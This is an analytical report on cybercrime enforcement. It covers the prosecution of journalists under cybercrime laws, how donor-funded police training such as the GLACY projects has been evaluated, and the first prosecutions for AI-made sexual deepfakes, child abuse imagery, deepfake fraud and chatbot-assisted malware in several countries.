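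Cybercrime laws make less difference to complaints by officials. A politician who files a criminal complaint leaves the work and the cost to the police, instead of paying a lawyer to sue for damages. In 2021 the Philippine Supreme Court said that the expense of civil suits makes it harder to use libel to harass critics. But about 160 countries still have criminal libel, so officials there had this advantage before cybercrime laws existed. The newer laws mostly expand what they can ask for. In March 2025, for example, Jordanian police arrested the publisher Omar Al Zayood on a complaint by a former prime minister, under a law that also covers criticism of public bodies.

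In Nigeria, prosecutors kept charging journalists after the reform but under other clauses, which looks more like retaliation than a preference for easy cases. In the Philippines, most of the thousands of complaints have nothing to do with the press, and people probably file them mostly because the procedure is cheap and easy. Repealing the offence there would free much police time, even if powerful people found other ways to pursue reporters.

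In countries like Nigeria, limits on arrest would probably help more than better definitions of offences. Requiring a warrant to detain someone over published words, or a presumption of affordable bail, would reduce the days in custody that make up most of the punishment. These rules would still apply if prosecutors switched to a different offence. They would work only if police obeyed them, though, and Ojukwu waited four weeks for a bail hearing to which Nigerian law already entitled him.

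## What police and court training programmes achieved

While Nigerian prosecutors were charging journalists under the Cybercrimes Act, Nigeria was a priority country in probably the largest international programme that trains police, prosecutors and judges to deal with cybercrime. Donors call such training capacity building, a term that also covers equipment and advice on drafting laws. Better skills could shift police work towards hackers and organised fraudsters, or simply produce more of the easy cases. Donors have funded courses for more than a decade, but hardly anyone has collected the case data that would show which happened.

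### The GLACY projects

The programme consists of three successive projects named GLACY (Global Action on Cybercrime). The European Union pays most of the cost, and the Council of Europe runs the projects. The Council is a separate organisation of 46 states that works on human rights and law, and it drew up the Budapest Convention.

The first project ran from 2013 to 2016 and supported seven priority countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, according to the GFCE, a forum for donors and recipients of this kind of aid. Its successor, GLACY+, added Latin America. It had a budget of €18.9 million and an end date of February 2024, according to Cybil Portal's *GLACY+ (Global Action on Cybercrime Extended)*, an entry in a public database of such projects. The entry lists 17 priority countries, and the Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime Extended (GLACY)+* later listed 20. The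 current project, GLACY-e, has a budget of €13.3 million for August 2023 to December 2028, according to the Council of Europe's *GLACY-e* (2025).

The projects help governments bring their cybercrime laws into line with the Budapest Convention. They also teach police to investigate online crime and examine computers, teach prosecutors and judges to handle electronic evidence, and connect all of them with colleagues abroad. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, runs the police training in GLACY-e. Eight "hub" countries (Chile, the Dominican Republic, Ghana, Mauritius, the Philippines, Senegal, Sri Lanka and Tonga) share what they have learned with their neighbours.

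Much of the effort goes into training trainers, so that courses continue after foreign funding ends. In Sri Lanka, local instructors taught 325 judges, some of whom then taught others. The Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime Enhanced (GLACY-e)* reports that a four-day workshop in Lima in November 2026 prepared 30 Peruvian judges and prosecutors to teach colleagues about gender and cybercrime. The Bucharest office that runs the projects added subjects in 2025, including AI and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

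Even if GLACY+ had spent its whole budget on its 17 priority countries and nothing on staff, each country would have received only about €140,000 a year, which is unlikely to transform a national police force.

### What the programme counts

*Evaluating cyber capacity building*, NRD Cyber Security's interview with Carolin Weisser Harris of the University of Oxford and Phil Sheriff of Royal Holloway, University of London, distinguishes outputs, outcomes and impact. An output is something a project delivers directly, such as a trained officer or a new law. An outcome is a resulting change in behaviour, such as the number of prosecutions under that law. Impact is the longer-term effect, such as less cybercrime. The table applies these definitions to the programme's main figures.

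| Figure | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 129 countries reached, 2016–2024 | Output | Whether a country had years of support or one online seminar |
| Almost 3,000 professionals trained in four years of GLACY+ | Output | Whether they still work on cybercrime, and on which cases |
| 44 countries helped with legislation, 2016–2024 | Output | Whether police use the laws, and against whom |
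| 25 new parties to the Budapest Convention, 2016–2024 | Output | Whether they answer other countries' requests for evidence |
| 32 arrests and 41 servers seized in an INTERPOL operation, 2025 | Outcome | Whether courts convicted the suspects |

The figures for 2016 to 2024 come from a Council of Europe summary, which gives no numbers for convictions, fair trials or the amount of crime. The EU Global Threats programme's *GLACY-e* lists the 32 arrests beside items such as the training of 40 Kenyan officers and prosecutors. The arrests came from Operation Secure, which targeted software that steals passwords. INTERPOL reported that police in Vietnam, which is not one of the hubs, made 18 of them, and police in Sri Lanka, which is a hub, made 12. GLACY-e supported the operation, but some of the arrests would probably have happened without it.

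A country counted as "reached" may have received very little help. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that in 2025 about 50 priority countries could get a broad range of help from the Bucharest office's projects, while some 90 others took part in at least some activities. The 129 countries counted as reached are probably a similar mix.

Joining the Budapest Convention has better evidence of reducing crime than most of the programmes' outputs. The study of denial-of-service attacks between 2004 and 2008 found that countries suffered fewer attacks once they enforced the treaty. But it is unclear how many of the 25 new parties joined because of GLACY. The office also attributes the growing interest since 2022 to the treaty's new protocol on electronic evidence and the adoption of the UN convention. Cybil Portal's *GLACY* credits the first project, which ended in 2016, with the accessions of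 the Philippines and Morocco in 2018, and the portal's GLACY+ entry credits the second project with the same accessions.

It is also hard to tell how much the help contributed to new laws, because nearly every country is reforming its laws and few are left for comparison. The office reports that 134 states had updated their criminal law in line with the convention by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. Cybil Portal's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2025) reports that about 95% of UN members had reformed their cybercrime laws or were doing so.

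### What independent evaluators found

Outside consultants evaluated the Council of Europe's work on cybercrime and human trafficking from 2018 to 2021 (Council of Europe, 2023). They read more than 300 documents, interviewed 135 people, collected 292 survey responses and visited four countries, of which only Morocco was a GLACY+ priority country. They found "unequivocal evidence" that the cybercrime work had been "highly successful". Nine cybercrime projects, with combined budgets of €50.6 million, had led to 30 changes in legislation, four in policy and one in practice.

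How much the programmes achieved depends on what counts as an outcome. The consultants counted a change in legislation as one, while Weisser Harris and Sheriff would call it an output. On the stricter definition, the evaluation found that the cybercrime projects produced one clear change in how the authorities work, while the trafficking projects produced 13 changes in working practices with about a ninth of the money. The comparison is a little unfair because six of the nine cybercrime projects were still running and had no final results yet. It still suggests that laws were much easier to change than the daily work of the police.

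Some of the evidence of wider influence was weak. For example, the consultants cited about 22.8 million Bing results for "Cybercrime and Convention" to show that the convention had affected political dialogue.

They examined more carefully why countries changed their laws, comparing 41 countries on ten conditions, such as pressure from the media or civil society, to find which combinations were associated with legislative change. Training and formal assessments helped but were not enough by themselves. Media attention and a government's own policy on cybercrime mattered most, and some countries changed their laws without the Council's training or assessments. However, 37 of the 41 countries reported that they had aligned their laws with the convention, so only four were left for comparison. Interviews and surveys also can't establish whether police solved more cases or fewer people became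 victims.

*Global Cybercrime* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, was more sceptical about American aid. GAO examined records from the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments, interviewed officials and questioned seven experts from international organisations. The departments asked trainees whether a course had been useful, asked foreign police about arrests, and counted requests for more courses. The State Department also planned to evaluate a forensic training centre in Estonia. Estonia ranked third of 194 countries in an international index of commitment to cybersecurity, so a good result there would reveal little about countries with weaker institutions. GAO concluded that, without a comprehensive evaluation, the overall results of the aid "will likely remain unknown".

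Several of the successes the State Department reported from its cyber training were terrorism cases. Philippine police arrested a suspect after monitoring terrorist groups' social media, and Colombian investigators took evidence from captured laptops. These may well have been good uses of the training, but they also show that officers who learn to search devices and follow people online can use those skills far beyond hacking cases, including against government critics.

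The State Department finished a broader evaluation in June 2025. According to GAO, it covered projects active between 2019 and 2023 and found significant progress on three of four goals, including new laws and treaty membership. Progress appears to have been weaker on the fourth, enforcement. The evaluators still documented more cybercrime arrests, and more prosecutions and convictions for "cyber-enabled crime", in a small number of priority countries. This is the most direct official evidence that training leads to convictions, but GAO's summary doesn't include country names or figures. The convictions could be for online fraud or, in some countries, for libel. The increase may also not be typical if the evaluators looked at the countries with the best results.

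The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* shows a similar gap between delivery and results. It covers a £4.5 million programme that trained judges, prosecutors and police in African countries including Nigeria and Kenya. All 11 outputs scored 4, up from an overall 3 the year before, but the rating for outcomes stayed at amber. The projects had no uniform set of outcomes, and the reviewers recommended creating one.

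The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)*, which covers a separate global programme, also rated outcomes amber, partly because some of the work "remain[ed] unmeasured". The programme collected 11 "change stories" about its successes. Its evaluators start from past changes and work backwards to judge whether the programme contributed, a method that the UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (22/23)* calls "outcome harvesting". This method can find unplanned results, but it easily misses courses after which nothing changed.

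In INTERPOL's 2025 survey of African member countries, 95% reported inadequate training, limited resources and a lack of specialised tools. Only 30% had a system for reporting cyber incidents, and 29% had a database for digital evidence. The respondents had some reason to stress their needs, since they would receive any further aid. But the missing databases are easy to verify, and they suggest that training often reaches officers who have nowhere to store the evidence they learn to collect. Staff turnover makes this worse. US officials and international experts told GAO that countries struggle to keep highly trained people, so a list of 3,000 trainees will include many who have since moved to other jobs.

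### Why nobody knows whether training works

Sheriff, in *A Tale of Two Conferences*, argues that the evidence for this kind of aid "remains weak" despite the large sums governments spend on it. He surveyed existing studies and found that researchers very rarely attempt randomised trials. Some practitioners think the effects are too diffuse to measure, or that stretched budgets should not pay for evaluation. Sheriff replies that people could have said the same about education, policing and development aid, where researchers eventually found workable methods.

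Small numbers make the effect of training hard to detect, though. If a country convicts 20 hackers a year, chance alone will typically move the total by four or five. A comparison of one year before the training with one year after would need a rise of about 13 convictions, or 65%, to be distinguishable from chance. Spending €140,000 a year is unlikely to produce a rise that large.

A test could use an earlier stage of the process, where the numbers are larger. Most countries can't train all their police at once, so a donor could choose at random which districts go first without denying anyone a place. Researchers would then compare the share of reports in which police identify a suspect in the trained districts and in those still waiting. If they also recorded the offence in each case, they could see whether any extra suspects were anonymous extortionists or people who had insulted a public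 official.

### Nigeria's convictions before and after

Nigeria's figures allow a rough comparison over time because the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), the country's main anti-fraud agency, reports its convictions every year.

| Year | EFCC convictions |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 312 |
| 2019 | 1,280 |
| 2020 | 976 |
| 2021 | 2,220 |
| 2022 | 3,785 |
| 2023 | 3,175 |
| 2024 | 4,111 |

The total rose thirteenfold in six years. It covers all the agency's work, including corruption and bank fraud, but online fraud makes up a large share. Many of the fraud cases begin with the arrest of a group of young romance scammers and end in guilty pleas.

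Foreign training may have contributed, since Nigerian officials took part in GLACY+ and in British and American courses. There is little sign that the Budapest Convention did, because convictions had already risen sevenfold by 2021 and Nigeria joined in July 2022. Better forensics also seems an unlikely explanation. An assessment by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) found that the police cybercrime centre had forensic laboratories, but that Nigerian agencies still used outdated forensic tools, duplicated work and coordinated poorly. Group arrests and guilty pleas need much less technical skill than tracing an anonymous intruder. Most plausibly, the agency found a kind of case it could win and brought many more like it.

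Those convictions still matter because the frauds were real. But a donor that judged its training by the EFCC's conviction totals would reward the agency for doing more of the easiest cases, whether or not the organisers of the scams ever went to court.

### Aid to countries that prosecute journalists

At least three of the 20 GLACY+ priority countries (Nigeria, the Philippines and Benin) have prosecuted journalists under cybercrime or similar digital laws. In 2019, a court in Benin jailed a reporter under the country's digital code. Bangladesh, Kenya, Mali and Niger were not priority countries, but the Cybil entry lists them among the countries GLACY+ covered.

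This overlap does not show that the training led to the prosecutions. The Philippines created its cyber libel offence in 2012 and Nigeria created its cyberstalking offence in 2015, both before their police could have taken a GLACY+ course. In a testimonial on the Council of Europe's website, a Philippine contributor credits the Budapest Convention as the basis for the national cybercrime law. But the convention doesn't require countries to punish libel, and Philippine legislators added that offence themselves.

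It is also unclear whether priority countries treat journalists worse than other countries do. The count of three in 20 priority countries is 15%, while the 30 countries that Brouillette and colleagues chose for their growing use of cybercrime laws against journalists are at most 20% of all countries with such a law. Because the criteria differ and the count of three is a minimum, we can conclude at most that the overlap is no larger than chance might produce.

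Treaty membership and training did not stop the prosecutions of journalists. A Manila court convicted Maria Ressa two years after the Philippines joined the convention, and Nigeria has kept charging reporters since it joined.

Training could also make such cases easier, most obviously where police use phone records to find a reporter or a source, as they have in Nigeria. Some courses cover subjects close to speech offences. In 2025 a sister project to GLACY-e in Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus taught police and prosecutors about "criminal disinformation", which may include foreign interference in elections but which a government could stretch to cover its critics. Donors would need to know which trained units arrested whom to find out whether this happens, and the programme's published figures don't include that.

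### The conditions donors attach

American law sets the firmest condition. According to GAO, the Leahy law bars US aid to any foreign security unit that credible reports link to a "gross violation of human rights". In practice, officials apply this mainly to killings, torture, rape and enforced disappearances. A police unit that jails a reporter for four weeks on a judge's order would probably pass the vetting. Experts on GAO's panel complained that the vetting creates extra work and confuses participants. They also said the United States usually offers no help in countries that harbour cybercriminals, although these are prime locations for ransomware gangs. Strict conditions can therefore keep aid away from the places where it might prevent the most crime.

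Britain requires officials to complete an Overseas Security and Justice Assistance assessment of whether the help could contribute to human rights abuses. The reviewers of the Africa programme reminded its managers that every project needs one before it starts. They also recommended adding human rights to the risks the programme monitors, so it was presumably not monitoring them systematically while it trained police in Nigeria and Kenya. An assessment done before a course begins can't show what the officers do afterwards.

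The GLACY projects' aims include human rights. GLACY+ was meant to strengthen enforcement "while ensuring compliance with international human rights standards", and in 2021 it commissioned a study of human rights in Sierra Leone's cybercrime legislation. The Budapest Convention requires members to limit police powers with safeguards such as judicial supervision where appropriate. Nigeria joined the convention even though its cybercrime act let police obtain communications data without a prior court order.

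The convention's own committee assesses whether members apply the treaty, but it suspended this work for about four years to draft the new protocol. Its last report before the pause, adopted in 2017, dealt with penalties. The Council of Europe's trafficking treaty has a stronger system, in which independent experts visit each member country and publish their findings. The consultants linked these visits to 76 changes in practice across 38 countries between late 2016 and 2021. Similar experts on cybercrime could ask every member how many people it had convicted of each offence and how many journalists it had charged. Governments that prosecute critics would have little reason to agree to this, but the European Union could ask for the same figures as a condition of the next round of training.

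## First prosecutions for AI-made sexual images, fraud and hacking

If the new AI offences follow the pattern of older computer crimes, few will lead to convictions, most defendants will be young and live near their victims, sentences will be light, and any fall in offending will be brief. South Korea is the best test because its police handle more than a thousand sexual deepfake cases a year and publish the totals. Defendants there fit the pattern, and so far sentences do too. Detection does not, because Korean police now identify a suspect in most of the cases they record. Recorded offences also fell by about a quarter in 2026.

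### South Korea before the crackdown

South Korean police handled few sexual deepfake cases in the first years after the offence was created in 2020. From March to June 2022 they solved 786 cybersex crimes, a category that also covers child abuse material and secret filming. Only 30 involved fake videos, 한국법률일보 reported. In 2023 police recorded 180 deepfake offences and found a suspect in 48% of them, a much lower share than for other digital sex crimes, according to Michigan Public's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*. Another police count gives 168 offences for 2023, presumably because it covers slightly different articles of the law.

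South Korean courts were lenient. ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* describes a lawmaker's review of rulings on 87 people indicted since 2021. Fewer than a third went to prison, and nearly 60% received suspended sentences, fines or acquittals. Judges tended to reduce sentences for remorse or a clean record. Chang Dahye, a researcher at the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice, said in the Michigan Public story that many judges consider the damage less severe than in sexual violence with physical contact.

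Fewer than a third of the 87 people, at most 28, received prison sentences. Police recorded 477 deepfake offences between January 2023 and July 2024 alone, which means fewer than six prison sentences for every 100 recorded offences. That rate is low, but the rate for hacking in England in 2018 was lower still, at about one in 2,000.

Korean judges can give persistent offenders long sentences. In October 2024 a Seoul court gave the main defendant in the Seoul National University case ten years in prison, which an appeal court later cut to nine. Police caught him only after a reporter, Won Eun-ji, posed online as a like-minded man and spent about two years gaining his trust.

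### The crackdown of 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 unconfirmed lists of schools with deepfake victims spread online in South Korea, and on 28 August police began a crackdown. Police had received 297 reports of deepfake sex crimes in the first seven months of the year. By 25 September they had received 812, including 367 since the crackdown began, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). Reports averaged 1.4 a day through July, 5.5 a day in August before the crackdown, and 12.7 a day in its first month.

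The number of offences cannot plausibly have risen ninefold in two months. Many victims had probably not known about the images or had not thought it worth going to the police. The heavier penalties cannot explain the increase either, because the legislature did not pass them until the end of September.

Police then ran two year-long campaigns against cybersex crime. *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (Financial News, 2025) reports the results of the first, and *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026) reports the results of the second. Both articles relay police announcements.

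| | Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 – Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cybersex crimes recorded | 3,270 | 4,413 | 4,411 |
| Crimes solved | 2,273 (70%) | 3,411 (77%) | 3,267 (74%) |
| Suspects arrested | 2,406 | 3,557 | 3,430 |
| Suspects detained | no figure | 221 | 148 |
| "False video" offences recorded | no figure | 1,553 | 1,168 |

An "arrest" in these statistics means police have identified a suspect and opened a case against them, often without holding them. Detention means custody before trial and requires a judge's warrant.

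The 3,557 arrests are for all cybersex crime, though they often appear in articles about deepfakes. The 1,553 "false video" offences undercount deepfakes, because Korean law treats a deepfake of a minor as child abuse material. Adding those cases gives 1,827 deepfake offences for the first campaign. Police solved 1,462 of them and arrested 1,438 people. The Korea Herald reported that offences involving minors are counted in both categories, but the four categories add up to exactly the total of 4,413, so none can have been counted twice.

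Police solved 48% of deepfake offences in 2023, and the share later rose to 80%. Moon mentions more undercover work, detection software and cooperation from Telegram. Publicity probably helped too, since a girl who learns that boys at her school are sharing fake nudes can often tell police whom to question.

The wider law may also have raised the share of offences solved without any improvement in detective work. Victims often complain about anonymous accounts, but police usually discover possession or purchase of deepfakes by examining the records of someone they have already caught. If police solve 50 of 100 complaints and then find 50 buyers in a seller's messages, they have solved 100 of 150 offences, and the rate rises from 50% to 67% even though they are no better at tracing anonymous accounts. Something like this happened in the second campaign, when police arrested a man in his twenties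 who had advertised deepfakes of customers' acquaintances since 2023, and also caught 112 men who had sent him photos and bought the results.

Police detained 72 of the 1,438 deepfake suspects (5%), slightly below the 6% for all cybersex crime. Pretrial detention is a poor guide to the eventual sentence, and there seems to be no court tally yet for the people caught in either campaign. It is therefore unknown whether judges have become stricter since the maximum sentence rose to seven years.

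### Did offending fall in 2026?

Police say deepfake offences fell 27%, from 1,603 in January to October 2025 to 1,176 in the same months of 2026. These figures must use a wider definition than the 1,168 in the table, probably one that includes deepfakes of minors, because a ten-month total cannot exceed the total for a longer period that includes those months. On the table's narrower definition, offences fell 25%, or about 21% after allowing for the 16 days missing from the second campaign.

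김 reports that police attribute the change to tougher punishment and a response across the whole government. The change is the best evidence so far that the new penalties deter, and it has lasted longer than the six weeks for which the 2022 seizures reduced denial-of-service attacks. But police records are much weaker evidence than the decoy machines' counts of those attacks.

Delayed reporting could account for the whole fall. The scandal led victims of old offences as well as new ones to come forward, and police kept recording those cases for months. If 427 of the offences recorded in 2025, a little over a quarter, dated from earlier years, then offending did not change between 2025 and 2026. That is plausible given how quickly reports had risen.

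Less policing seems a weaker explanation. Undercover investigations more than tripled, to 879, and led to 877 arrests. In the second campaign, police also recorded 30% more illegal filming offences and 66% more offences involving other illegal sexual content, so they were still pursuing cybersex crime. However, ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*, an automated summary of a press report, puts deepfake arrests at 419 for the first seven months of 2026, or 60 a month, half the rate of the first campaign. If both figures count the same thing, police may have been looking for deepfakes less than before.

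Arrest totals also depend on the police timetable. Police made 1,506 arrests in the first seven and a half months of the second campaign, through the end of June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*. They made another 1,924 in its last four months.

A count that doesn't depend on arrests would help show whether the decline is real. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that South Korea's national support centre for victims of digital sex crime helped 3,052 people aged 19 or younger in 2025, its first annual total above 3,000. That total covers every kind of digital sex crime, not only deepfakes. If the centre's deepfake cases also fall in 2026, the evidence for a real decline will be much stronger.

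Even after the fall, police recorded more than six times as many deepfake offences in ten months of 2026 as in all of 2023, though the wider law and more reporting probably explain part of the increase.

### Why so many suspects are teenagers

Teenagers made up 65% of deepfake suspects in 2021, 74% in the first seven months of 2024 and 80% by that September. Their share was 62% in the first campaign and 59.5% in the second (성, 2026, *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반 가까이가 10대…딥페이크는 60% 육박*).

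Police attribute teenagers' high share of arrests to their digital skills and to easy editing tools. Those probably contribute, but teenagers are also easier to catch. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate usually shows it to other pupils, and one of them may tell a teacher. *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (서울신문, 2026) reports that in July 2026 police in Gyeonggi Province dealt with eight boys from one middle school in a single investigation. The boys had made and shared deepfakes of ten girls. An adult who sells deepfakes to strangers has no classmates who might report him, so teenagers' share of arrests is likely to be higher than their share of offenders.

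The heavier maximum sentence has little effect on most of them. Four of the eight boys were under 14, the age of criminal responsibility in South Korea, and police sent them to a juvenile court, which can order supervision or education but cannot convict them. The other four went to prosecutors, who can also pass a minor's case to the juvenile court. The more immediate consequences come from outside the courts. The Asia Business Daily reports that a school violence committee in South Chungcheong Province ordered a high school student to change schools after police found deepfakes of three classmates on his phone. If Nagin is right that arrest deters mainly through its social consequences, such a transfer could deter other pupils more than a seven-year maximum sentence.

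Applying the age shares of suspects to the recorded offences gives a fall in 2026 of about 29% for teenagers and 22% for adults. This method is crude because suspects are not a random sample of offenders, but offences seem to have fallen by roughly similar proportions in both groups. If publicity and school lessons had deterred pupils in particular, the fall should have been much larger among teenagers.

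One officer's case shows that a mild response may not deter later offences. *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026) reports that police arrested an officer at a Seoul station on 16 September 2026 after an undercover operation identified him. They accuse him of making more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew over more than two years on the force, and they found about 5,600 illegal images and videos in his possession. According to the newspaper Edaily, before he joined the police, prosecutors had suspended an indictment against him in a similar case, which means they thought there were grounds to charge him but chose not to. As an officer he knew the law, and he had already learned that he could be caught without being punished.

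Korean police have also pursued harder cases, though. During the second campaign they arrested 38 operators of illegal sites and detained 16 of them, or 42%, compared with about 4% of all other suspects. They also froze 3.35 billion won (about $2.4 million) in proceeds and acted against some 70 sites. Such cases can take years. The co-leader of a ring that offered to make humiliating fakes of people's acquaintances, then blackmailed those who responded, stayed free for more than five years, according to Financial News' *'I'll Make Humiliating Photos of Your Acquaintance'* (2025). He was 21 when Seoul police caught him, so he must have been about 16 when they started looking.

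### The first cases under the American law

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, writes that a woman near Columbus began to receive anonymous threats and fake videos of her having sex with men, including her father. Strahler, one of the friends who comforted her, was sending them. Two days after she went to the police, officers questioned him and he confessed.

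The local authorities charged Strahler with minor offences in January 2025 and ordered him to stay away from the woman, but he went on harassing her and others. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that the authorities brought more charges in April, further women came forward in June, and the FBI took over. Being caught quickly did not stop him, which counts against the deterrence hypothesis. Prison will stop him, but only because he can't reach his victims from there, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. Few offenders are this persistent, so his case is weak evidence of how a first arrest affects the average one.

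In September 2026 a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years. The new act's maximum for a deepfake of an adult is two years, so at least 13 of the 15 came from charges under older laws, to which he also pleaded guilty. WHIO-TV lists these as cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used over 100 AI models through the web, so shutting down one service would hardly have slowed him.

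Federal prosecutors charged two more men in May 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* names them as Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. Their alleged victims included actresses, elected officials and, in Hernandez's case, private women. According to the complaints, Shannon, 51, published at least 240 albums, and visitors opened his page 2.1 million times. The FBI identified him by comparing his profile picture with driving licence records. Hernandez, 20, allegedly posted 113 albums of at least 50 women and made some of the albums from high school graduation photos.

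Beck counted only these three defendants by mid-July 2026, fourteen months after the act became law. They are not the easy targets that the discretion hypothesis predicts. Millions of people had viewed the pictures that Shannon and Hernandez allegedly posted, and Strahler had pursued at least six women. The fame of some victims may have influenced which cases prosecutors chose, since a deepfake of a senator attracts more attention in Washington than one of a student. Beck doubts that the act will do much about isolated cases in which a former boyfriend or a classmate makes a few images.

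Prosecutors still use older laws for such cases. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a cyberstalking charge against a New York man who had posted AI-made nudes. Offenhartz reports that in Pennsylvania, two teenage boys received probation in March 2026 for making explicit images of classmates at a private school. Their case, like the Korean ones, involved young offenders, victims they knew and a light penalty.

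In June 2026, after a tip from the Italian authorities, officials also used the act to seize two websites that published deepfakes of famous women. French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run the sites.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's first conviction for creating a fake intimate image came in June 2026. Police did not have to trace the man because his phone already carried monitoring software. Several investigations of anonymous Grok users, however, have stalled.

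In October 2026, William Yeates became the first person sentenced under Australia's 2024 federal offence, for making and sharing explicit AI images of a teenage girl. The judge imposed two years and three months, about a third of the seven-year maximum for someone who made the material, but released him at once on a three-year recognisance order, under which he stays free if he behaves, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). The judge found that he had no malicious motive.

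Another Australian offender, Anthony Rotondo, had already received a larger financial penalty in a civil case. In September 2025 the online safety regulator won A$343,500 against him for posting deepfakes of prominent women. Because the regulator did not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, civil penalties may be a better tool than prosecution against adults with money, but they would be nearly useless against a 15-year-old.

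### Images of child abuse

Sentences for AI-made sexual images of children have been far heavier, and almost all were imposed under older laws. In England, a 1994 amendment extended the law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs. Prosecutors used it against Hugh Nelson, who turned ordinary pictures of real children into abuse images with 3D software that had AI functions. He was sentenced to 18 years in October 2024. Police found him because he offered to sell his work to an undercover officer.

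State courts in the United States have imposed long sentences under their own child abuse laws. A former vending machine supplier for schools in Gilmer County, Georgia, received 40 years in September 2026 on 118 counts involving more than 150 victims (Croft, *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*, 2026). A student's report had led investigators to him (WSB-TV, *Student report led to man’s child sexual exploitation case*, 2026). Federal sentences are usually shorter. A South Dakota man received 12 years (News Radio KOTA, *Man Sentenced to 12 Years for AI-Generated Child Pornography Crimes*, 2026), and another man there received five years in October (News Radio KOTA, *Man Sentenced to Five Years for AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). A Utah man with altered images on his phone also received five years (U.S. Department of Justice, *Washington County Man Sentenced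 to Five Years’ Imprisonment*, 2026).

Police in Alaska detected Anthaney O'Connor after he contacted them in August 2024 to report another man's sexual interest in children. He is serving 5.8 years for receiving child abuse material and making his own with AI, according to Alaska Native News' *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography* (2026).

In August 2026 a federal appeals panel limited the American laws, holding that the Constitution protects people who privately keep AI-made abuse images at home, as long as the images show no real child. The panel relied on decades-old precedent about private possession of obscene material. Cole notes that the defendant, a software engineer, still faces charges for producing and distributing such images. Prosecutors who charge only possession may now have to prove that the images show a real child, much as the Korean prosecutors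 in Goyang had to prove that the women were real.

The available counts cannot show whether these long sentences have reduced the crime. The American clearing house for child abuse reports received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from about 67,000 in 2024. According to Bloomberg, the vast majority came from Amazon, which had searched the data it collected to train AI models, so the increase mostly reflects that search. Smaller counts are easier to interpret but leave out more. Japan's National Police Agency says its officers learned of more than 110 cases in 2025 in which someone had used generative AI or similar tools to sexualise a child's picture, and it warns that there are also hidden cases.

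### Fraud and malware

Fraudsters who use AI face ordinary fraud charges. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about $46 million from victims across Asia. The charge was conspiracy to defraud, an offence that long predates AI. The gang used deepfake video calls to reassure victims who asked to see the woman they were writing to, and many of those arrested were young digital media graduates it had hired.

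In a larger Hong Kong case, early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video meeting in which every colleague was a deepfake. Police had arrested nobody for the fraud when they disclosed it. They had arrested six people in a smaller scheme that used stolen identity cards and face-swapping software to apply for loans. Applying for loans requires local documents and bank accounts. The Hong Kong arrests therefore came in cases where the offenders worked or banked in the city.

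International operations catch more people, but their figures do not separate out the AI cases. OCCRP's *Interpol* (2026) reports 5,811 arrests and 152,808 cases over four months in an anti-scam operation across 97 countries. That is about four arrests per 100 cases, well above the English charge rate for fraud, although police in such operations pick cases where they have leads.

Japan has convicted people for writing malware with chatbots. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no training in computing, three years in prison, suspended for four years. He had built a program that could encrypt files and demand a ransom, using parts he got from several chatbots without revealing his purpose. Police reportedly found it after arresting him over false identity documents. Making a computer virus has been an offence in Japan since 2011, and a conviction does not require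 a victim. There is no evidence that Hayashi's program harmed anyone.

In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who had allegedly used a program improved with ChatGPT to open mobile phone lines in other people's names. Japan's National Police Agency says police are catching more minors for unauthorised access. In its March 2026 annual report on cyber threats, the agency also acknowledges that attackers who hide behind online anonymity run a relatively low risk of exposure. Chatbots may be widening the gap between offenders who are caught and those who are not, by bringing in careless beginners and helping experienced criminals work faster.

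The table lists cases in which the route to the suspect is public.

| Defendant | What led police to him | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Strahler, Ohio | A victim's complaint, then his confession | New act plus older crimes | 15 years |
| Cornelius Shannon, New Jersey | His profile picture | New act | Charged |
| British man, June 2026 | Monitoring software on his phone | New offence | Convicted |
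| School supplier, Georgia | A student's report | Child exploitation law | 40 years |
| Anthaney O'Connor, Alaska | His own call to the police | Older law | 5.8 years |
| Hugh Nelson, England | An offer to an undercover officer | Older law | 18 years |
| Ryuki Hayashi, Japan | An arrest for something else | Older law | Suspended sentence |

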